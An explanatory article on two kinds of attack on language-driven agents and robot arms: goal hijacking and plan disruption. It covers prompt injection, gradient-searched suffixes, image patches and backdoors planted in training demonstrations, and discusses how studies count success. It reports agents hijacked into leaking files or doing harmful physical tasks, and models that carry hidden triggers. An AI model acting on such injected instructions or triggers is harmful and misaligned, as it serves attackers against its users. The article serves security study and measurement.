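# Goal hijacking and plan disruption: two kinds of attack on language-driven agents

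## What separates the two attacks, and how each is counted

A language-driven agent is a computer program or robot that takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it in several steps chosen by a language model. Companies use such agents to handle email, write software and buy things on websites, and researchers use them to direct robots. The agent acts on what it reads and sees, so anyone who can change those inputs can change what it does, as can anyone who tampers with its model's training data.

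An attacker may aim to hijack the agent's goal or to disrupt its plan. Goal hijacking succeeds only if the agent carries out an action or task that the attacker chose, such as sending a private file to a stranger. Plan disruption succeeds if the agent fails at the user's task, stalls, or becomes too slow or costly, whatever it does instead. For example, disruption of a shopping agent succeeds if the agent buys the wrong item, buys nothing, or keeps opening the same two pages until its time runs out.

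### The agent and its loop

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system whose core decision module is a large language model that plans, calls tools, acts in an outside environment, observes the result and adapts. It divides the agent's work into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some of them. Four stages are enough to understand most attacks: the agent reads an instruction, plans, acts and observes, then returns to planning until it finishes or reaches a limit.

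A user might ask an AI office assistant to move Thursday's meeting to Friday and tell the people invited. The model plans to look up the meeting, calls a calendar tool and reads the entry it returns. It then calls the tool again to change the date, checks the reply, and calls an email tool to write to the guests. If the calendar tool's reply shows that Friday is full, the model can propose another day.

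A robot arm told to put the bowl on the plate goes through the same cycle with cameras and motors. The camera image shows where the bowl is, the model issues a small movement, and a new image shows the result before the model issues the next one. Many recent arms run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements without writing out a plan. Researchers often test these models in LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks that Bo Liu and colleagues released in 2023. The arm has to pick up, move, open and close household objects, and the simulator checks at the end of each run whether the objects are where the instruction required. Each run is therefore scored only as a success or failure, which suits the study of disruption. The score does not record what the arm did in a failed run, so researchers studying hijacking have to add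 their own check.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the software version of the loop. At step *t* the model receives a context, which is all of its input text: instructions, earlier messages, tool descriptions and tool results. It returns a reply, a tool call or both. Ordinary code runs the tool call, adds the result to the context and sends the enlarged context back to the model, until a stopping rule ends the run. In this description the model keeps no memory between calls, so hostile text that enters at step 3 affects the model through the context, and it can keep doing so at later steps unless something removes it.

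### How an attacker reaches the agent

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text the agent processes. The injection is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the instructions sit in a web page, email, file or tool output that the agent later reads on somebody else's behalf. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The office assistant, for example, reads its user's request and the text of a calendar entry as one stream of words, even if a stranger wrote the entry.

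An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, by tampering with training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a certain phrase in a document or a certain object on the table, and then does something else. The attacker must influence some of the training data and, later, what the agent sees. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in language models survived both further training by a later user and additional safety training.

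For robots that rely on cameras, attackers can also alter the picture, either with a printed patch or by changing pixels too faintly for a person to notice. How well this works depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Partial knowledge, such as knowing the system's standing instructions or its list of tools, is called grey-box access. Attackers can get around limited access by building an attack on a model they can inspect and then using it on a closed one. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers and found that most attacks on agents succeed with black-box access alone.

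An attacker can use any of these routes for either goal hijacking or plan disruption. For example, an attacker can plant a sentence instructing the assistant to forward the inbox or to stop using its calendar tool, or use a backdoor to train a robot arm to hand over a knife or to freeze.

### The two objectives written out

The trajectory of a run, τ, is the full record of what the agent read, did and observed. *U* is the set of trajectories in which the agent completes the user's task, and *G* is the set in which it carries out the attacker's chosen action or follows the attacker's chosen path. The attacker picks a change δ from Δ, the set of all changes the attacker can make. Δ might contain every text of up to 200 words in one email, or every sticker below a certain size. Models and environments vary from run to run, so each δ gives a probability for each outcome rather than a fixed result.

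Hijacking: choose δ in Δ to maximise P(τ ∈ *G* | δ).

Disruption: choose δ in Δ to minimise P(τ ∈ *U* | δ).

The hijacker must specify in advance what belongs in *G*. The disrupter needs only a definition of *U*. If slowness counts as failure, *U* must exclude runs that exceed a stated limit on time or cost. Without such a limit, the count misses an attack that leaves every answer correct but multiplies the bill.

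Some studies use a looser criterion than either of these. Bazinska and colleagues say that an attacker exploits a vulnerability whenever the model's output under attack differs from its normal output. By that definition, a correct answer in different words would count as a successful attack. They therefore add a score to their benchmark, from 0 to 1, for how close the output comes to what the attacker intended, which again measures hijacking.

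### Counting a hundred runs

An attacked run can end in four ways, depending on whether the attacker achieves their goal and whether the agent completes the user's task. The invented numbers below describe an agent that attempts 100 tasks under attack.

| | User's task done | User's task not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal reached | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Attacker's goal not reached | 45 | 25 | 70 |
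| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

The agent completes the attacker's chosen task in 30% of attacked runs (the target success rate) and fails to complete the user's task in 41% (the task failure rate). It completes the user's task in the remaining 59%. This share is the agent's utility under attack, which the agent-security benchmark AgentDojo reports alongside target success.

The 41 failures under disruption can include tasks the agent would have failed without an attack. Suppose the same agent attempts the same 100 tasks with no attack and fails at 12. Subtracting this base failure rate leaves a net effect of 41 − 12 = 29 percentage points, compared with 30 for hijacking. These figures don't show that either attack is easier, because with 100 runs in each condition the 95% margin of error on the net effect is about 12 points either way.

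An agent can reach the attacker's target by mistake, so target success can have a base rate even without an attack. An office assistant almost never emails an unknown address unprompted, so nearly every such email results from the attack. But a robot arm told to take the left cup will sometimes take the right one by mistake. If the attacker's target is the right cup, those mistakes inflate the score unless the researchers measure how often they happen without an attack and subtract that rate.

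Much of the confusion in this field comes from the phrase "attack success rate", which has no fixed meaning. The hundred runs above could support at least five values for it:

- 16%, if the agent must do the attacker's task in place of the user's
- 30%, if it must do the attacker's task, with or without the user's
- 33%, if the figure is the share of otherwise successful runs that the attack spoiled (29 of 88, assuming that the attack rescued no run that would have failed)
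- 41%, if any failure at the user's task counts
- 55%, if any departure from a clean, successful run counts

Shahriar and colleagues complain that the field lacks universally comparable measures beyond attack success rate. The example suggests that attack success rates are also hard to compare unless researchers state which cells of the table they added up.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tested an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that has long since been superseded. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average when the testers tried each attack once, and 80% when they tried it 25 times. If every attempt had carried an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost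 always have been enough. The lower figure means that success was concentrated in some cases, while attacks rarely worked in others.

A hijacker needs only one success, because a sent email can't be taken back, while a disrupter has to succeed every time the user tries again. If attempts are independent, the invented rates give the hijacker a 66% chance of at least one success in three exposures (1 − 0.7³), while a user who tries up to three times is left with nothing only 7% of the time (0.41³). Assuming independence understates the user's risk if the hostile text stays in the inbox or the trigger object stays on the table, because the second try may well fail for the same reason as the first.

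### Whether failure is the easier target

A simple argument that disruption must be easier than hijacking is that a disrupter accepts any of the many ways an agent can fail, while a hijacker accepts only one outcome. For example, if an image classifier has 1,000 possible labels, an attacker who wants any wrong label has 999 acceptable results, while an attacker who wants the label "ostrich" has one.

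The argument can be made exact. Suppose that the attacker's target excludes the user's task, so that no trajectory lies in both *G* and *U*. Every hijacked run is then also a failed run, and for any change δ

P(τ ∉ *U* | δ) ≥ P(τ ∈ *G* | δ).

Since this holds for every δ, it holds for the best hijacking attack. An attacker who only wants the agent to fail can use that same attack and do at least as well as the hijacker. If a better disruption attack exists, the gap between the two attackers widens.

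The proof is sound, but it applies only when both attackers face the same agent and tasks, with the same access and the same budget of effort. Differences in effort alone can outweigh the other factors. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest attack already in AgentDojo reached its target in 11% of cases, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute raised this to 81% by designing new attacks for that model. Comparing a carefully tuned hijack with an off-the-shelf disruption, or the reverse, is therefore weak evidence of which aim is harder.

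The inequality is also about the best attack of each kind, which researchers may not find. A search for a hijack can measure its progress towards a fixed target. A search for disruption often starts by pushing the model away from its normal action, which may lead to another action that works just as well, since a bowl can reach a plate by many paths. A study may therefore report less disruption than hijacking even when the target excludes the user's task. In that case, its disruption attack was not the strongest available, because its hijacking attack would have caused more failures.

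The inequality also doesn't always hold after the base failure rate is subtracted. Suppose an agent fails at 40% of its tasks without an attack, and a hijack succeeds in 30% of runs, all of which would have failed anyway. Total failure stays at 40%, above the 30% hijack rate, but net disruption is zero, which is below it.

Even where all the conditions hold, disruption may be only slightly easier than hijacking. Failure can be unlikely even when there are many ways to fail, because a good agent puts most of its probability on success. An agent working in a loop can also see the result of a wrong step and correct it, unlike a classifier, which gives a single answer. A disrupter therefore has to keep the agent off course until the end of the run, while many hijacks need only one irreversible action during it.

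The condition that fails most often in practice is that the attacker's task rules out the user's. The office assistant can move the meeting, tell the guests and also forward the inbox. In the table, 14 runs ended this way, and they count towards hijacking but not disruption. Vassilev and colleagues allow for this when they describe a hijacked agent as performing the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the user's. CAISI's rule likewise counts an agent as hijacked once it completes the malicious task, whether or not it completes the legitimate one. When agents can do both, neither rate sets a bound on the other. An attack could achieve its goal in 80 of 100 runs and leave the task failure rate at its base of 12%, which would suit an attacker who hopes to go unnoticed.

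The argument also loses its force when the "failure" is itself a precise behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues list several ways researchers have used indirect prompt injection to make a system unavailable. One has the model carry out a long background task before it answers, another forbids it to use a certain tool, such as web search, and a third has it swap letters for look-alike characters so that later tool calls break. In each case the model must follow a particular instruction from an untrusted source, as it must in a hijack. Similarly, an attacker may want a robot arm to stop dead while it holds a glass over the edge of a table. Other ways of making the arm fail are no use to that attacker, so the search is as narrow as a hijacker's. Whether such an attack counts as hijacking or disruption depends on the scoring. If a study counts only the chosen behaviour as a success, it has measured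 a hijack, even though the attacker gains only a failed task.

### Where the terms come from

The distinction is older than language-driven agents. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on spam filters to 2004 and credit two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, with independently discovering in 2013 that gradients could guide the search for images that fool a classifier. Researchers came to call such an attack targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen label, while a later method, DeepFool, looked for a small change that would produce any error. Several studies of robots and agents keep these terms, using "targeted" for hijacking and "untargeted" for disruption.

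Computer security also distinguishes attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. In the NIST taxonomy, an integrity violation forces a system to misperform and produce output that aligns with the attacker's objective, while an availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. Integrity corresponds only loosely to hijacking, and availability to disruption. NIST counts every attack that makes a classifier err at deployment as an integrity violation, including untargeted attacks. By the same logic, an arm that drops the bowl because of a doctored image has suffered an integrity violation, even though the attacker wanted only failure. A hijacked assistant that leaks its user's files falls partly under a third category, privacy compromise.

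Perez and Ribeiro (2022) popularized the term "goal hijacking" in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They studied applications built on GPT-3, a text model without tools, and used the term for diverting a prompt from its original purpose to printing a phrase the attacker chose. Once models could send email and move money, attackers could aim for actions instead of printed phrases. CAISI now uses "agent hijacking" for a kind of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. Read literally, that definition would include harmful actions nobody chose, but CAISI's scoring rule limits it to the attacker's task.

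Practitioners mostly learn about these ideas through the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. In December 2025 it released its first such list for agents, with input from more than 100 contributors, and ranked goal hijacking first (OWASP, 2025). *Agentic Security*, a presentation by one of the list's leaders, describes goal hijacking as an agent being steered "toward someone else's objectives" (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

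That list has no entry for plan disruption. The closest is "cascading failures", in which one fault or malicious event spreads through a chain of connected agents. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a false alarm that leads a company's defensive agents to shut down the company's network. The category requires the fault to spread, so it does not cover a single agent that an attacker has caused to fail.

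OWASP's separate list for language-model applications comes closer with *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers requests that overload a service or run up its owner's bill ("denial of wallet"), as well as the theft of a model through mass querying. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that the entry rose from tenth place to sixth in the August 2026 edition, while prompt injection stayed first. An attack that makes an agent fail quickly, by persuading it not to use a tool it needs or leading it to the wrong page, consumes nothing unusual, so it falls outside this category too. Academic schemes accommodate such attacks better. Bazinska and colleagues list denial of service and the manipulation of decisions and behaviour as separate objectives, and Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety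 aLIgnment*, separate attacks that take control of a model's output from those that only degrade its performance.

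## Household-robot planners: a direct comparison with an unexpected result

*Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares hijacking and disruption on the same household-robot planners. Disruption succeeded more often on one planner, which is consistent with the argument that disruption should be easier because a plan can fail in many ways. Hijacking succeeded more often on two others, by as much as 40 percentage points.

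A household-robot planner is a language model that receives a request and a description of a room and writes a list of steps, such as walking to the counter and picking up a mug. Separate software turns the steps into movement. Researchers built one of the three planners, TaPA, for this work. *Embodied Task Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes how they had GPT-3.5 write plans for rooms with known contents and tuned a model on the results. In use, an object detector lists what it finds in photographs of the room, and TaPA plans with the objects on the list. The other two are general models. Otter reads images and text, and Llama-2-chat is Meta's chat model. All three planners date from 2023, so their success rates are out of date.

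The researchers also built a dataset, EIRAD, of 1,000 cases in simulated homes. Half are for untargeted attacks. The other half each have a target task, which is harmless in 450 cases and harmful in 50. A harmless target might be to switch on the television when the user has asked for coffee.

### What the attacks optimised

Both attacks add a suffix, a string of text at the end of the user's request. A computer search chooses the suffix using the model's gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access. Let *x* be the request and the scene, *s* the suffix, *y* a plan that serves the request, and *y\** the plan the attacker wants. In simplified notation:

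Targeted: choose *s* to minimise −log P(*y\** | *x*, *s*).

Untargeted: choose *s* to minimise log P(*y* | *x*, *s*).

The targeted search makes the attacker's plan more likely, and its loss reaches zero when the model is certain to write that plan. The untargeted search makes the proper plan less likely. Its loss has no lower bound and doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

The two attacks also had different success criteria. A targeted attack succeeded if at least one step of the plan came close to the target, while an untargeted attack succeeded only if the output was unrelated to the user's request. Liu, Chen and colleagues automated the scoring with BLIP-2, a vision-language model. For targeted attacks, they started the search from keywords drawn from the target task.

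| Planner | Untargeted attack succeeds | Harmless target succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| TaPA | 100% | 72% |
| Otter | 80% | 95% |
| Llama-2-chat | 57% | 97% |

Disrupting TaPA took only nine search iterations on average. Attacks on that planner reached harmful targets 22% of the time, much less often than harmless ones. If the researchers ran each of the 50 harmful cases once, that is 11 successes, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 35%. Even the top of that range is far below the rate for harmless targets.

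### Why the order reversed

The scoring rules favour hijacking. Suppose the user wants coffee, the attacker wants the television on, and the planner writes nine steps for making coffee and one for switching on the television. This plan counts as a successful hijacking but would not count as a successful disruption, because it is still mostly about coffee. The inequality stating that disruption is at least as easy as hijacking therefore doesn't apply here.

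The untargeted test also misses ordinary failures. A plan that looks for the mug in the wrong room leaves the user without coffee, but it is still related to the request. The 57% on Llama-2-chat may therefore understate how often the user's task would have failed. The study doesn't report how often plans fail without the attack, so it is also unclear how many of those failures the attack would have caused.

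Keywords gave hijacking a second advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced them to speed up a slow search, but a suffix that starts with words about the television is also already partway to a plan that mentions the television. An attack meant to disrupt the plan has no equivalent starting point. Both this advantage and the point about scoring are inferences from the method.

But neither advantage can explain the whole pattern, because both also applied to TaPA, where disruption worked better. Something about the planners must also matter, possibly how many ways each can word the same plan. The untargeted loss penalises one wording of a good plan, and a general chat model can express that plan in many others. Suppose a model gives each of ten wordings of a good plan a 9% chance and everything else 10%. Removing one wording and rescaling the rest lowers the chance of a good plan only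 from 90% to 89%. TaPA learned to write plans in a narrow format, so it may have had fewer alternative wordings. The narrow format could also make TaPA harder to steer to a chosen plan. This explanation fits the figures, but three planners are too few to establish it.

One check would be to count how many of Llama-2-chat's hijacked plans still served the user. If few did, the search for disruption was weak, since the hijacking suffixes caused more failures. If most did, the two attacks measured different things.

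Later work shows that disruption can be very effective when the search for attacks directly rewards planning failure. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a language model to rename the actions and objects in a planning problem. A conventional planning program would still solve the renamed problem. The attack model earns most of its reward when a checker finds that the target model's plan doesn't reach the goal, so an attack that only changes the wording of a good plan earns nothing. The best attacks cut planning performance by over 70%. These were formal planning problems rather than robot chores, and the attacker controlled every name in them, which is far more control than adding a suffix gives.

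### Which plans a robot could carry out

Liu, Chen and colleagues also ran a user study on whether the plans from successful attacks could be carried out. Participants judged 45% to 48% of the plans from untargeted attacks to be executable, compared with 72% to 95% for targeted attacks with the researchers' method. Combining these figures with the success rates changes the result for TaPA. Disruption succeeded in 100% of cases but would produce an executable wrong plan in 45% to 48%, while hijacking towards a harmless target succeeded in 72% and would produce one in 52% to 68%. If only executable plans count, hijacking towards a harmless target therefore succeeds more often than disruption on all three planners.

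An attacker who wants disruption may not care whether the robot can execute the plan, because an impossible plan also leaves the user's task undone. It matters much more for physical harm, since a robot usually has to move to spill, cut or break something. Many jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to accept harmful requests) don't produce a plan the robot can execute. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes harmful-looking robot plans that fail because they call functions that don't exist, contain logic errors or require movements the robot can't make.

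Attacks on camera images show a similar contrast. *ADVEDM* (2025) compares attacks that distort a model's perception of a whole scene with attacks that make it miss one object or perceive one that isn't there. In driving tests, the single-object attacks produced the decision the attacker intended, one that was valid but wrong, 72% to 81% of the time on average, versus 14% to 20% for the whole-scene attacks. On a robot arm, the whole-scene attacks led to error messages saying that the requested objects were not on the table. The study counts these as failed attacks, but they would be successes for an attacker trying to disrupt the task.

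Executability probably also affects how soon people notice an attack. An error message gives the owner a reason to investigate, but a robot that does the wrong chore without errors may finish before anyone looks. This is an inference, because judgements of executability do not measure whether the user would have noticed the attack.

Some disruption is also hard to notice. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, inserted short safety warnings into the audio transcripts of four models that chose actions for a simulated home robot. The attack needs no access to the model, and it needs no optimised text because the model is supposed to respond the same way to a real warning. With results pooled across models and defences, a single warning caused a complete stop in 2% to 34% of trials, depending on its wording. In multi-turn conversations, the rate reached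 98%.

When Steinberg and Gal added instructions that made the models less likely to stop, some models instead raised false alarms or kept acknowledging the warning without continuing the task. The researchers count these responses as disruption, along with complete stops, and note that a waiting robot may not trigger anomaly detection. They also measured disruption without an attack, and Qwen3-VL showed it in 10% to 60% of these control trials, depending on its defensive instructions. The attack may therefore account for little of a high disruption rate on that model.

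*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that disruption that makes a robot unavailable at a critical time can be as consequential as a hazardous action. For example, a robot that stops while bringing someone urgent medicine could do more harm than one hijacked into switching on a television.

### The suffix attack on newer planners

In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the EIRAD suffix attack on three 2026 models. They tested each model in ProgPrompt, which writes household plans as programs, in VoxPoser, which plans movements for a robot arm, and in the household simulator AI2-THOR. They counted only tasks that the planner completed when it was not under attack. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of those tasks in which the planner produced a plan for the attacker's goal, and the second is the share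 in which the simulated robot achieved that goal.

| Model | ProgPrompt | VoxPoser | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% / 19% | 74% / 34% | 17% / 13% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 60% / 31% | 76% / 33% | 7% / 7% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 29% / 11% | 58% / 23% | 7% / 7% |

The attack still changed many plans, but it achieved the attacker's goal in at most about a third of tasks. In ProgPrompt and VoxPoser, between 48% and 62% of the hijacked plans failed when executed, depending on the model. The 2024 user study suggested that fewer would fail, perhaps because people judged plans on paper, while the simulator enforced reach, object positions and the order of actions. The targets and planners also differed, so the comparison is rough.

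Liu, Wang and colleagues designed a stronger attack that leaves the user's request unchanged and gives the planner false information about the room. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the planner adopted the attacker's goal in 99% of tasks on average, but the robot achieved it in only 46%. Many of the failed hijacks presumably disrupted the user's task too, although the study doesn't report how often.

The study also measured how much each attack changed the robot's sequence of actions. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in VoxPoser, the EIRAD suffix changed the sequence more than the false information did (14.3 versus 10.0 on the study's scale) but achieved the attacker's goal less often (in 34% of tasks versus 42%). Some of the extra changes were irrelevant or impossible actions, which don't help a hijacker but may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the plan.

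Even harmless text can disrupt a planner. The researchers tested neutral text similar in length and style to each attack. With text matched to the EIRAD suffix, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy in ProgPrompt fell from 45% to 19%, though it stayed at 69% in AI2-THOR. Part of an untargeted attack's apparent success can therefore come from adding irrelevant text, and only a control with neutral text can separate that effect from the effect of the attack itself.

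### Hijacking without access to the model

The 2024 attack needed the model's parameters, which an attacker usually can't get for a commercial robot. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, assume an attacker who can't see inside the planner but can observe the room in advance and give the robot commands, as a visitor to a shop or factory might. The attacker uses a separate language model to turn a harmful aim into a series of innocent-looking actions. A rule-based program then checks that the robot could perform them.

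The attacker gives the robot its orders, so there is no user's task to disrupt. The researchers instead report how many commands pass the planner's safety checks and how many of those produce the intended physical outcome. With GPT-4o in a simulated home, 93% passed and 78% of those worked, or 72% of all commands. Without the feasibility check, which tests in advance whether the robot can carry out the actions, 88% passed but only 42% of those worked, or 37% of all commands. The check therefore almost doubled the attack's physical success rate. The exact rates are uncertain, because elsewhere the study reports that between 60% and 75% of the commands that passed worked for every model tested, a range that excludes the 78% reported here.

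On a real robot arm, 18 of 20 malicious instructions passed the checks and 12 produced the intended result (60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%). For safety, the researchers used a toy in place of a person and water in place of toxic liquid, but told the planner that the person and the toxic liquid were real. They also supplied the objects' coordinates, which removed perception errors that might have stopped some attacks.

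Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested five other attacks on a GPT-4o planner in the AI2-THOR simulator. With no guardrail to screen commands, the harmful outcome occurred in 48% of runs on average, ranging from 32% to 55%.

These results make harmful hijacking look more practical than it did in 2024, when attacks with harmful targets succeeded on TaPA only 22% of the time, even though the attacker had full access to the model. But the newer attackers had the advantage of issuing the commands themselves, and they faced different planners and tasks. Huang and colleagues also didn't test disruption, so their work doesn't show whether hijacking would still beat it on a current planner if both attackers had the same access and were scored by what the robot did.

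## Robot arms trained on tampered demonstrations

An attacker can hijack a planner that writes its steps in words by changing one line of the plan. Vision-language-action models usually write no plan, so an attacker who wants to hijack a robot arm has to control its movements directly, often for hundreds of steps. One way to do this is with a backdoor. These models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering an arm through a task. Each recording includes the instruction, along with the camera images and the movement at each step. Developers often train on large collections that nobody has checked closely, and an attacker can add recordings in which a certain object is on the table and the arm does something the instruction doesn't ask for.

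In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran eight existing attacks on three models in one framework and found that the attacks mostly made the arm fail or freeze. The tests used four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which object the arm must move, Goal varies what the arm must do, and Long combines several steps in each task.

Six of the eight attacks act at run time on an untampered model. PGD and FreezeVLA change pixels in the camera image, RoboGCG adds text to the instruction, and UADA, UPA and TMA put a patch in the camera's view. The other two, BadVLA and TabVLA, are backdoors. TabVLA trains the arm to open its gripper when the trigger appears. Li and colleagues also built their own backdoor, BackdoorVLA. The table gives each attack's average over the four suites.

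| Attack | What the rate counts | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Arm stays still | 17% | 20% | 2% |
| RoboGCG | Arm stays still | 79% | 7% | 0% |
| FreezeVLA | Arm stays still | 95% | 73% | 60% |
| UADA | User's task fails | 100% | 39% | not run |
| UPA | User's task fails | 94% | 44% | not run |
| TMA | User's task fails | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| TabVLA (image and text trigger) | Arm stays still | 95% | 92% | 93% |
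| BadVLA (red mug as trigger) | User's task fails | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| BackdoorVLA | Attacker's task completed | 75% | 52% | 48% |

The run-time attacks were much less effective on the other two models than on OpenVLA, while the two older backdoors worked on all three. However, only the last row of the table gives results for hijacking.

TMA's 100% on OpenVLA is a disruption rate, although its full name, "targeted manipulation attack", suggests that it belongs with BackdoorVLA. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) designed TMA in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. An arm's movement at each step consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. TMA pushes one or more of these numbers towards a value the attacker chose, but that value doesn't correspond to a task. Forcing the number usually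 ruins the user's task, and both studies count ruined tasks. RoboGCG raises a similar problem, because its designers wanted specific wrong movements, while the table counts runs in which the arm stayed still.

Li and colleagues warn that failures the attack did not cause inflate some of these rates. The SpatialVLA models backdoored with BackdoorVLA completed only 19% of the Long tasks when no trigger was present, so an attack that had no effect on them would still score 81%.

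### BackdoorVLA

Li and colleagues built BackdoorVLA by tampering with 4% of the demonstrations. The trigger combined an object in the scene with a code word in the instruction, and the target was a whole sequence of movements taken from elsewhere in the benchmark. The arm carried out that sequence in 58.4% of triggered runs, averaged over the three models and four suites. The average was 82% on the Object suite but only 28% on the Long suite, where the tasks vary more and a few tampered examples can't cover the variations.

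The code word alone was more effective than the object alone, reaching the target in 67% of runs compared with 46%. But an attacker who relies on a code word must get it into the user's instruction, which is harder than leaving an object on a table.

Li and colleagues then ran three of the attacks on a physical Franka arm controlled by π0-fast. BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's task, such as putting a piece of chicken on a plate, in 50% of triggered runs. Without the trigger, the same models completed the user's task in 60% of runs and failed in the other 40%. TabVLA froze the arm in 20% of runs, and the arm failed its task in 42.5% of runs with a printed TMA patch. If an untampered arm also fails about 40% of the time, the patch had almost no effect.

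### Planting a failure and planting a goal

*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts a robot arm without teaching it any wrong movement. The attacker has full access to the model and trains it in two stages. The first stage changes only the part that processes images, so that a picture containing the trigger produces very different internal features from the same picture without it. The similarity between the two sets of features fell from 0.98 to 0.21 (1 means they point in the same direction). The second stage freezes the image part and trains the rest of the model on normal demonstrations. The rest of the model is therefore never trained on the features the trigger produces, and when they appear, the arm's movements become incoherent. The arm starts normally, then drifts off course and misses its grasp.

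The study scores the attack with a formula that corrects for base failures:

Score = min(1, (1 − *s*ₜ/*b*ₜ) × *s*₀/*b*₀)

Here *s* is the backdoored model's success rate and *b* the untampered model's, with the trigger in view (*t*) or absent (0). In one test, the untampered model picked up a drink can in 70% of runs with the trigger in view and 80% without it, while the backdoored model did so in 0% and 70%. The score is (1 − 0) × 70/80 = 87.5%. The first factor excludes failures that the trigger object would have caused by its presence alone. The second lowers the score of a backdoor that damages normal performance, since that damage could expose the backdoor.

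The backdoored OpenVLA completed at most 5% of its tasks when the trigger was in view, in each of four LIBERO suites and with each of three kinds of trigger.

Hijacking requires demonstrations of the attacker's task. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) supplied them in an attack called GoBA, described in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, which was released a month before *AttackVLA*. The attacker contributes only data and needs no access to the model. In the main experiment, 10% of the demonstrations showed the arm picking up a box with a toxic-material label and putting it on the right side of the table, whatever the instruction said.

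When the box was present, π0 failed at the user's task in every run and completed the attacker's in 97.0%. OpenVLA failed at the user's task in 98.9% of runs but completed the attacker's in only 58.4% (the match with BackdoorVLA's average is a coincidence). Zhou and colleagues also counted attempts, in which the gripper touched the box but the arm didn't finish the attacker's task. These made up a further 37% of OpenVLA's runs. In 2% to 3%, the gripper touched nothing.

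Other tests weakened the hijack more than the disruption. In one, Zhou and colleagues reduced the share of tampered demonstrations from 10% to 2%. Target success fell from 85% to 67%, while task failure stayed above 99%. At 1%, only half of the tasks had any tampered demonstrations, and target success fell to 23% and task failure to 57%. In another test, they put two extra copies of the trigger object on the table. Target success fell from 62% to 27%, but the user's task still failed in more than 95% of runs. The arm often swung between the copies, or picked one up and then stopped moving.

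The attacker's task can also be too hard for the robot. When the task was to pick up a knife, the hardest object to grasp, the arm succeeded in 26% of runs and tried but did not finish in 59%.

### One tampered demonstration in a hundred

At a 1% tampering rate, GoBA lost most of its control. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to hijack an arm at that rate. The attacker has white-box access and tampers with a small number of demonstrations, leaving their instructions unchanged. The attacker also has to run the fine-tuning, because the method changes how the model learns. The threat therefore applies to companies that outsource training or download a finished model. Although the tampering rate is low, the attack requires more access than GoBA, whose threat model also covers an attacker who only uploads data.

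For each LIBERO suite, the researchers used five demonstrations of the attacker's task. In Spatial, for example, the task was to put a cup on a plate, and the five demonstrations replaced five of the original 500. They tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 on four suites, with 500 triggered and 500 normal runs for each of the 16 combinations of model and suite. A hijack counted only if the arm finished the attacker's task and the object came to rest in the right place.

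Five examples are too few for sustained control partly because they cover so few situations. The arm's movements determine what it sees next, so a small error can put it in a position that none of the recordings show, where its next error is likely to be larger. A long task also gives the arm more chances to fail. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time once the arm has reached it, the whole task succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

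The normal examples also interfere with the tampered ones. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error, and almost all of the adjustments come from normal demonstrations. Let *g*ₙ and *g*ₐ be the gradients of the error on normal and attacker's examples, ρ the tampered share and η the size of the adjustment. One step on the mixture changes the error on the attacker's examples by about

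−η[ρ‖*g*ₐ‖² + (1 − ρ) *g*ₙ·*g*ₐ].

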